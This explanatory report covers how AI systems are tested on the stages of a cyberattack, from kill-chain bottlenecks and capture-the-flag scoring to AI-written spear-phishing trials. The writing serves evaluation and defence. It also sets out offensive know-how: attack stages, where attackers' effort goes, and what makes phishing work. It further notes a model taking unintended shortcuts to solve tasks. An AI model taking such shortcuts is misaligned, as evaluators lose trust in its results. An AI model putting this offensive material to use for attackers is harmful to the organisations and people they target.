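# Testing AI systems on the stages of a cyberattack and publishing the results responsibly

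## What is the cyber kill chain, and why test AI systems stage by stage?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage a computer system against its owner's wishes. In a serious attack, an intruder has to choose a target, find a way in, stay there, reach the machine that matters and get something out of it. These steps call for different skills. AI companies, universities and government institutes now test how many of these steps an AI system can carry out, alone or as a person's assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, extensive research shows that AI systems can already support attackers at several steps. Testers often use a list of steps that network defenders drew up more than a decade ago with human intruders in mind.

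### One break-in in seven stages

The best-known list of attack stages is the cyber kill chain of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, all at Lockheed Martin, described seven stages of an intrusion into a computer network in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They borrowed the phrase "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it means the steps in striking a target: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Military planners call it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole sequence.

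Suppose an intruder wants the clients' tax files from a forty-person accounting office. In *reconnaissance*, she reads the office's website and learns who handles invoices and what software the staff use. In *weaponization*, she combines a remote-control program with code that will start it, and hides both in an ordinary-looking document. *Delivery* is the email that carries the document to a bookkeeper. When he opens it, a flaw in his document reader lets the hidden code run, which is *exploitation*. *Installation* sets up the remote-control program so that it stays on his machine. The program then contacts a server that the intruder runs, which gives her *command and control* and lets her work on his computer from her own. The last stage is *actions on objectives*, in this case copying the tax files.

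The flaw in the document reader is a vulnerability, a fault in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should not allow. Code that uses the flaw is an exploit. A vulnerability is a zero-day if no fix exists yet, and an n-day if it is public but some systems still lack the patch.

A case from Lockheed Martin's network shows why defenders like to think in stages. In March 2009 the company's incident team caught three malicious emails from the same intruders. The first two exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that was public but not yet patched. Adobe had announced it in February and released a patch on 10 March. The third used a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, but the attack failed because the intruders had reused their backdoor and part of their mail route, and the defenders recognised both. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that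 a single effective countermeasure at any stage stops the attack. They picked a case that supports this conclusion, and it comes from a company with its own response team, which an accounting office does not have.

The model also puts much of the attack into its last stage. The tax files are probably not on the bookkeeper's computer, and his account may not have access to the server that holds them. The intruder must first gain more rights than the account has (privilege escalation) and then move from the computer to the server (lateral movement). Hutchins and colleagues mention movement inside the network under actions on objectives, the last stage, but do not assign privilege escalation to any stage. An AI system could therefore do well on the first six stages and still be unable to get from the bookkeeper's computer to the tax files.

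ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what real attackers have done, maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are the goals of an action, and techniques, which are the methods. Gaining higher permissions is a separate tactic from entering a network. MITRE notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary account but need higher permissions to achieve their goals. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks in the October 2026 edition. Older studies use 14 tactics because MITRE did not split "defense evasion" in two until April 2026. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intruder may return to the same one several times in a single attack.

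### Why testers look for bottlenecks

An AI model by itself only produces text. To test it as an attacker, researchers put it in a scaffold, software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Researchers usually test a single skill with a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the agent has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. To test multi-step attacks, they build a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines.

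Testing each stage separately shows how an agent does at later stages even if it would fail early in a full attack. When a test only runs the whole attack on a range, an agent that fails at the third step leaves no evidence about the later ones. A slightly better agent that gets past that step may then seem much more capable.

Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours, with 60 spent writing the exploit, 25 moving through the network and 15 on everything else. An AI system that makes exploit writing ten times faster cuts the 60 hours to 6, so the attack still takes 46 hours. The attacker can carry out only a little over twice as many attacks in the same time. Even if exploit writing took no time, the other 40 hours would remain. In general, if a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

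Movement through the network is now the main bottleneck. It took a quarter of the original 100 hours and takes more than half of the 46. A tenfold speed-up there would have saved 22.5 per cent of the attacker's time before the advance in exploit writing, and would save 49 per cent after it. How much an advance at one stage matters therefore depends on what AI can already do at the others, and a tester who follows only one stage will misjudge it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources.

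The example leaves out two things. First, attackers reuse exploits, which reduces the benefit of the AI system. Someone who uses the same exploit on ten offices spends only 6 hours per office writing it even without the system, so the system cuts her total from 46 hours per office to about 41. Second, hours of labour can understate the benefit when attacker and defender are racing each other. If a flaw has just become public and the office needs three days to patch it, an exploit that takes 6 hours to write is ready in time, but one that takes 60 hours of one person's work probably is not.

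The same reasoning applies to chances of success as to hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that an attack succeeds as the product of the probabilities of its stages. With six stages at 90 per cent and one at 10 per cent, the whole attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. Raising one of the strong stages to 100 per cent increases that to only 6 per cent, while raising the weak stage to 90 per cent increases it to 48 per cent. If an attacker has two independent ways in, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 51 per cent, so testing only one route understates the danger.

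Multiplying the stages' success probabilities gives the correct probability for the whole chain only if each one is estimated with all the earlier stages completed and the network as they left it. A CTF starts the agent from a tidy position that its designers chose, so multiplying CTF scores gives only a rough estimate, which researchers still need to check on cyber ranges. Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values as illustrative.

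AI companies have built the idea into their safety rules. OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the large AI developers' industry body, advises companies to map the chain and look for the steps that hold attackers back, and warns that these may be at any stage. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), existing benchmarks miss command and control and the chaining of several exploits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using ATT&CK as a checklist so that testers do not measure only one kind of threat, such as attacks on websites.

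### When better AI would mean more attacks

A faster attack does not have to mean more attacks. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, working with a panel of security experts, has asked what keeps the number of attacks where it is. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* give three conditions under which an advance in AI would significantly raise the rate:

- The advance helps with every rate-limiting step, meaning every step that gets steeply harder the more often attackers do it.
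- No important "thermostatic" effect is at work, such as retaliation or better defences in response to a rise in attacks.
- The advance does not help defenders to the same degree.

The institute describes the work in *AI and Cybersecurity* as an early and partial draft. Its forecasts are dated because they treat capable agents as still to come. The conditions are less dated, though each needs some qualification.

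The rate-limiting step of an attack is not necessarily the slowest one. In the accounting example, exploit writing is the slowest step, but if the intruder's main difficulty is finding offices that run the flawed software, writing exploits faster gains her little. Golden Gate Institute for AI makes this point with denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from hijacked machines. Crude floods depend on the supply of easily hijacked machines and of profitable victims without protection, and AI adds little to either. Subtler floods imitate real users and must be tailored to each website, which AI can do. Some limits lie outside the technical chain. The institute counts laundering stolen money as a step, for example, and no exploit-writing test will measure that. Still, requiring help with *every* rate-limiting step is too strict as a general rule. Where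 the attacker's working hours are the limit, help with one large step already doubled the number of attacks. And an AI system that makes each attempt more likely to succeed produces more successful attacks from the same number of attempts, as the institute acknowledges in *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*.

Surges in attacks do correct themselves, but slowly. A panellist for the Golden Gate Institute for AI describes how ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, all seize on a cheap new exploit at once and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. The attack rate then falls, but only after the damage is done. AI may also weaken this self-correction. Attackers now hold back zero-days because using one may reveal it, and replacing it is expensive. If AI made zero-days cheap to find, attackers would have less reason to hold them back. The institute adds that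 AI could bring in poorer attackers who worry less about retaliation.

Defenders benefit too. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats a claim by the AI company Anthropic that large technology firms using its Mythos model found zero-days five to ten times faster, with more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found in the first month. These are the developer's own figures, and they count flaws found rather than fixed. Fixing takes longer because a company has to test a patch before relying on it, while an attacker can try things out and discard what fails. According to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), near-term advances will probably favour attackers by shortening key stages of an attack and making sophisticated exploitation easier. The attackers' advantage should be greatest against organisations like the accounting office, which have spent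 little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI removes the basis for that assumption by making even marginal attacks worth an attacker's time.

### More attackers, or more attacks from each

AI can raise the number of attacks by enabling people who could not attack before or by helping existing attackers do more, and these two effects are easy to confuse in tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates them by splitting risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. A hundred attackers who each make ten attempts a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success, produce 50 successful attacks a year. Doubling either the number of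 attackers or the attempts each makes raises that to 100.

The arithmetic does not account for who is attacking. Newcomers are likely to be less skilled, so their chance of success may be lower than 5 per cent, and a police force has twice as many people to find. An experienced group that automates its work keeps its skill and may choose better targets. The two cases also require different evidence. Researchers have to measure uplift in beginners to learn whether AI creates new attackers. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it. To learn whether AI multiplies the attacks of experts, researchers need to know how much of the chain runs without supervision and how much that costs. In the hours example, the 60 hours are for someone who can write an exploit. A beginner who cannot write one would never finish, so an AI system that lets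 him finish in 60 hours changes more for him than a tenfold speed-up does for the expert.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that company safety rules focus mostly on help to non-experts and on fully autonomous attacks. It leaves open how to weigh many slightly more capable novices against one actor operating at scale. Murray and colleagues found no single answer across nine attack scenarios. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and none of the four factors dominated. The estimates came from experts and, for most scenarios, from language models standing in for experts, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Testing can't settle the disagreement over attacker numbers, because a CTF or a range can measure success rates but no laboratory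 test counts the people who would decide to attack.

Publishing the results of such tests can help attackers as well as defenders, because most knowledge about attacks is dual-use. Suppose a laboratory reports that an agent has cut the time needed to write an exploit from 60 hours to 6. The accounting office, or more likely the firm that looks after its computers, learns that it must patch within hours, but the intruder also learns that she can stop paying a specialist. If the report includes the agent's design, its instructions or a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, she can skip much of the work. But if it leaves out so much that other researchers cannot check the result, defenders have to trust the laboratory's estimate of how much time they have left.

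## How is a stage of an attack turned into a scored test?

To score an AI system on one stage of an attack, researchers choose a task that represents the stage and decide what counts as success. They then have to relate the score to something an attacker cares about, usually time or money, and most tests don't do this. If an agent solves six out of ten exploitation tasks, a defender still does not know whether an intruder now needs 60 hours or 6 to write an exploit. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to cover the whole process, from records of real attacks to an estimate of cost.

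### From real attacks to fifty tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a typical basket of attacks as AI models improve. They borrow the idea from inflation statistics, where a statistics office tracks the cost of a typical basket of goods.

To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches. They picked seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI:

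- phishing, which uses deceptive messages;
- malware, such as ransomware and worms;
- denial of service;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields;
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers;
- zero-day attacks.

The types overlap. The break-in at the accounting office would count as both phishing and malware, and also as a zero-day attack if nobody had yet fixed the flaw in the document reader. The Frontier Model Forum recommends more specific scenarios that identify the attacker, flaws, techniques, stages and likely damage.

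To find the bottlenecks, the team next asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, then applied its one-tenth threshold for a bottleneck.

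| Stage | Average share of the attack's resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These numbers come from very few people. Two experts estimated seven of the attacks, and only one estimated each of the other six, with a colleague commenting afterwards. A single attack can also change an average greatly. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The team chose the attacks because they did exceptional damage. An intruder who attacks small offices with borrowed tools probably spends a much smaller share of her effort on weaponization.

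The team took 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. Some tasks require the agent to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others require it to avoid detection by security software, or to reach a goal in a small simulated network. Experts sorted the tasks into four levels of difficulty, from "strawman" tasks, which only check that the model can follow instructions, to hard ones that challenge experienced practitioners.

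The last step combines the results into a "cost differential score" for the model. The plan was to measure how long the AI system takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.

### What the 2025 trial measured

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. The agent could issue up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both strawman tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Many failures came from simple mistakes. The model mistyped commands or used options that did not exist, and when a standard tactic failed, it often kept trying small variations of it.

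The model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace), 30 per cent at malware development, 11 per cent at reconnaissance and 6.25 per cent at exploitation. The team suggests that the model did better at operational security because those tasks depend less on long sequences of exact syntax.

The team reports only the success rate out of the four quantities planned for the cost score. It did not compare the model's speed with people's, measure how much expertise a user would still need or test how well the attacks scale, and it gives no overall cost score. A chart in the paper shows likely cost reductions for each stage and attack type, which the team inferred from the success rates.

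That inference is weak, because the same success rate can save an attacker very different amounts of work. A rate of 6.25 per cent is one success in sixteen attempts. If an attempt costs a dollar and the attacker can see at once whether it worked, she pays about $16 for work that might have taken a specialist days. If she has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the checking takes her two working days.

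The model's best result was in evasion and operational security, which the team links mainly to installation and command and control. In the survey, those two stages together took about a tenth of an attack's resources, so an AI system that did both at no cost would make the average attack only about 10 per cent cheaper. Staying hidden may still matter a great deal because it affects whether the attack succeeds, but a score based on cost would not measure that effect.

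Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reuses the tasks. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Part of the gain since Gemini 2.0 Flash came from the set-up, because the later agents could search the web and had 10 to 200 attempts at each task. Google DeepMind also introduced 13 harder tasks that simulate attacks from start to finish and cover all seven types. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them in preliminary tests. The company therefore concluded that the model had passed the early-warning threshold but had not reached the capability level that the threshold is meant to warn of.

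Estimating the cost of an attack from a score still requires judgement. Google DeepMind treats the solved tasks as a proxy for how much cheaper the model would make an attack, and its security experts review the results before deciding. One or two experts per case study had also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate.

### Flags, checkpoints and repeated attempts

Flags are useful mainly because a program can check them, so nobody has to interpret a long log. But a correct flag does not show how the agent obtained it. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the eleven hard tasks it solved. Google DeepMind counted both as solved after experts read the logs and concluded that the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

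Scoring by the flag alone also misses partial progress. If one agent gets into the bookkeeper's computer, gains administrator rights and fails at the last step, while another never gets in, both score zero. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) adds checkpoints to ten fairly easy tasks by breaking each task's published solution into milestones, such as recovering a password or gaining higher rights. An agent's score is the share of milestones it reaches.

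In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten tasks, so flag scoring would have given them all zero. With checkpoints, the ten models in the main test scored from 5 to 35 per cent, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max the highest. The team set a limit on price and gave each agent only 60 steps, so these are not scores for the strongest models of 2026.

To decide whether an agent had reached a milestone, human raters had to read its log, which took up to an hour even after practice. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore had one AI model summarise each log and another mark the milestones. They compared the marks with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans. Agreement depended heavily on the choice of model,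 and with one summariser it fell below zero whichever model did the marking.

Partial credit has its own bias because every milestone counts the same. An agent can score points for easy early discoveries without getting near the step that stops real attackers. Milestones taken from a published solution can also penalise an agent that finds another way in. The team did not see this in the logs that people checked, but each of its tasks has only one solution path.

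The number of attempts can change a score as much as the choice between flags and checkpoints. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of solving the task within 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance within 200. Under the rule used for Gemini 3 Pro, where one success is enough, it would probably fail the task with 10 attempts and pass with 200.

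The better scoring rule depends on the stage. An attacker writing an exploit can fail 200 times on her own copy of the software without anyone noticing, so she needs only one success. Inside the accounting office's network, a single failed attempt may set off an alarm, so the average success rate is the better measure.

### Limits on tokens and money

An agent can also keep working longer on a single attempt. Testers limit this with a token budget, the amount of text the model may process. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives agents 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and up to 100 million for an attack on a cyber range. Performance on the ranges would probably keep improving with a budget above 100 million.

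A token budget makes it easier to compare results over time, but models given the same budget can differ greatly in cost. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a range run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The two perform about equally on the institute's short tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts on such tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an advantage that is missed when models are compared only by success rate at equal token budgets.

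In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks from security competitions, and stopped any attempt that cost more than $2.10. To see the effect of a smaller budget without running the models again, they went back over the finished runs and counted a task as solved only if the agent had spent no more than $0.80 on it. The share of tasks solved fell from 86 to 76 per cent for DeepSeek v4 Flash and from 74 to 56 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost less than three percentage points because it solved most tasks within the lower limit.

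The team also reports the cost per solved task, including money spent on failures, which is $1.16 for GPT-5.5. Some models' totals are higher than one pass through the task set could cost under the limit, so the team appears to have divided the cost of three passes by the number of tasks solved in one. If so, each task GPT-5.5 solved would cost closer to 40 cents. Neither figure includes labor, which may be a larger expense for an attacker.

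Larger budgets helped much less with defence. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents investigate recorded attacks by searching security logs. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. The agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had already missed the important clue.

Their results also show that a model can score low because it refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 declined all 117 Cybench attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 per cent at first and 87 per cent after OpenAI verified the team's account, although the team warns that other things may have changed between the runs. Scores like these measure a product with its safeguards on, so they provide little evidence of what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed.

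### Scoring the difficulty of a whole operation

A count of solved tasks means little without knowing how hard the tasks were, which experts usually have to judge. AISI grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks in its comparison of open and closed models, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. By this measure, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from solving apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to solving their first expert-level tasks in 2025. However, an apprentice has less than a year's experience in the trends report and one to three years in the later comparison.

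Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, has proposed a finer scale that also covers operations with several steps. *Introducing SOLVE+*, an early version published for comment in 2026, scores a test's difficulty before any model attempts it. Test designers split the operation into steps and rate each step, usually from 0 to 10, on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering (deceiving people). They rate a sixth, planning and orchestration, once for the whole operation. Irregular leaves out malware development, which DeepMind tested as a skill, because it regards malware as ordinary programming combined with capabilities already on the list.

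The ratings *c* for the *n* capabilities in a step combine into a single score:

step score = ln[exp(*c*₁) + exp(*c*₂) + … + exp(*c*ₙ) − (*n* − 1)]

A step might be rated 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three capabilities. The exponentials of these ratings are 20.1, 6.7 and three ones, which add up to 29.8. Subtracting 4 to cancel the effect of the zeros and the offset leaves 25.8. The natural logarithm of 25.8 is 3.2, so the need to stay hidden raises the difficulty only from 3.0 to 3.2. If operational security were also rated 3.0, the difficulty would be 3.7.

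The formula treats the scale as logarithmic. One extra point means about 2.7 times the difficulty, and two equally hard demands together score about 0.7 points higher than either alone. The hardest demand therefore largely determines a step's score.

Irregular scores the operation by putting the step scores through the same formula and adding a fifth of the planning rating. Its example is a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step is moving to a second computer, at 3.4, followed by collecting and removing data, at 3.0. Both are in Irregular's "easy" band, which runs up to 3.9. The planning rating of 4.2 adds 0.8, and the whole operation scores 5.4, which is medium. An agent could therefore be capable of every step but unable to complete the whole operation, so Irregular publishes the step scores alongside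 the total.

The arithmetic is exact, but the ratings used in it are matters of judgement. Designers choose each rating from a table that describes the levels in words, and colleagues review their choices. In reconnaissance, for instance, 0 means the task supplies all the information about the target, and 10 means a well-protected target is actively working against the search. Irregular calls the scale subjective and describes dividing the planning rating by five as its current best estimate. The scale also measures difficulty for people, and models can fail at things people find easy.

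### Human working time as a yardstick

Evaluators can also measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to its short cyber tasks.

Testers assign each task a length, which is the time it takes a human, and record how often the model solves it. They then fit a curve of success rate against task length, which usually slopes downward. The model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. A common curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *b* is 1 and *h* is one hour, the model's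 horizon is one hour at a 50 per cent success rate but only 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the stricter 80 per cent threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The horizon is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to deceive staff or move through a network.

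In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the later rate nearly sixfold. Leaving out any one model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on a single release. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks.

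Other measurements of cyber tasks give similar rates. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) reports that his June 2025 work found a doubling time of about 5 months and a horizon of 6 minutes at 50 per cent success for the best models of the time. Lyptus Research, a security firm, tested models with the help of ten professionals. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months and the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, again at 50 per cent success, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

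The horizons are much harder to compare. Going from 6 minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, which would take more than two years at either study's rate, yet less than a year separates the models. Faster progress may explain some of this gap, but the different set-ups probably explain much of it. Peters gave models a single shot at each task, while Lyptus allowed them two million tokens. A horizon is meaningful only together with the tasks, success rate and budget used to measure it.

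AISI's tasks are too short to measure the newest models in its analysis. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Both models are well above the earlier trend, but nobody can say how far. To locate a horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. A model that almost never fails at that length could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

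The token limit and a deliberately simple scaffold hold scores down, which keeps the method usable a little longer. Without the limit, AISI finds success rates so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. The institute's cyber ranges contain longer attacks, but it had only two ranges at the time, too few to fit a curve. It is now building harder tests. Human timings are also harder to collect for longer tasks, because an expert would need a working week to provide one timing for a 40-hour task.

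## How well do AI systems research targets and deceive people?

Before the intruder can use the flaw in the bookkeeper's document reader, she has to learn that he exists and get him to open her email. Researchers can test how well an AI system researches targets by checking what it finds out. Testing how well it gets people to open an email involves deceiving real people, which makes those tests slow, small and hard to compare.

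### Mapping machines and learning about people

Reconnaissance consists of two jobs. One is mapping machines, where the intruder works out which of the office's computers she can reach from the internet and what software they run. The other is learning about people, such as who pays the invoices, whom he works with and what sort of email he would expect. Capture-the-flag tasks, such as those in Google DeepMind's trial, tend to test the first job because their targets are computers. Irregular rates both jobs as a single capability, so readers can't tell from its reconnaissance rating alone which of them made a task hard.

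Testers can score either job on accuracy (the share of reported findings that are true), coverage (the share of available facts that the system found), and whether a finding helped at a later stage. Suppose a test network runs 20 services and an agent reports 15, of which 12 exist. Its accuracy is 80 per cent and its coverage is 60 per cent. The testers can calculate both because they built the network.

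Nobody has a complete list of the facts that can be found about a person. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) had AI systems profile 30 computer scientists, with their consent, and people then checked every fact. It measured coverage by the average number of facts and sources found, which does not show how much the systems missed. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only how well a system extracts facts from the social media profiles of 14 participants. The system found 96.6 per cent of the facts it should have found, and 97.9 per cent of the facts it extracted were correct. One very long profile accounted for 20 of the 25 omissions, partly because the system listed only 12 of that person's 28 certifications.

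### A phishing trial with 101 volunteers

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested the whole process, from researching a target to getting them to click, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. The researchers said they would use these details to send targeted marketing emails, but didn't mention phishing or say that they would record clicks. A university ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to the volunteers afterwards.

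The team randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. The control group received a lightly adapted spam email, and 12 per cent clicked the link. The second group received emails written by human experts, and 54 per cent clicked. For the third group, an AI tool researched each person and wrote them an individual email, and 54 per cent clicked. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct its work first, and 56 per cent clicked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same volunteers and click rates, so it describes the same trial.

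The tool's profiles were correct and sufficiently detailed in 88 per cent of cases. In 8 per cent it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4 per cent it described someone else. Its task was easier because the volunteers had told the team where they worked or studied and in what field. Among people who explained their reaction to the email, about 40 per cent in the AI groups said that the personal details made them trust it, against about 20 per cent in the expert group.

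Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed on par with human experts, but the comparison is uneven. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate one for each person. The groups were also small. With 25 people, a measured click rate of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 70 per cent. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38 per cent) who got the email as intended.

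### Older people and university employees

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three phishing emails written by AI. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked the link. The paper calls them "compromised", but the link led straight to a page explaining the study, so nobody gave away a password or money.

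The success rate per email, rather than per person, was 4.5 per cent (12 of 268). That is far below 54 per cent, but these emails came from shared templates, without individual research, and receiving several within a few days may have put people on their guard. The lower rate therefore does not show that older people are harder to fool. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more convincing.

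Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of human and AI writers in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. They started from email addresses alone and found public information about 4,010 people. AI models running on the team's own hardware turned the search results into profiles and then into emails. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 people using the same kind of information, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

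| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0 per cent because it counts undelivered emails for that rate. It reports that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but among people with information online, the increase was by a factor of about 1.8. The larger figure compares recipients of personalised emails, who all had information online, with recipients of generic emails, most of whom had none, and the two groups may behave differently. The smaller figure uses generic emails that the team sent to 600 people with information online, who clicked on 32 of the 547 that arrived, or 5.9 per cent. Part of this smaller increase may come from the topic, since one of the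 two generic emails resembled messages from earlier training.

More information about a person did not help the AI. Click rates were 12.7 per cent among people with short profiles, 12.1 per cent among those with medium-length profiles and 6.3 per cent among those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models used long profiles less directly, but the median email repeated 17 per cent of the words in a long profile and 18 per cent of the words in a shorter one, a difference too small to explain much. People with a large public presence may be more suspicious of invitations from strangers.

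As in the earlier trials, a click led only to an explanation. The university had announced the exercise a week before, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised the rates, although the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team tested it on the attacks. Click rates may be very different at other workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2025 field test by Weinz and colleagues in which AI-written phishing had click rates above 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies.

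### From a click to a successful attack

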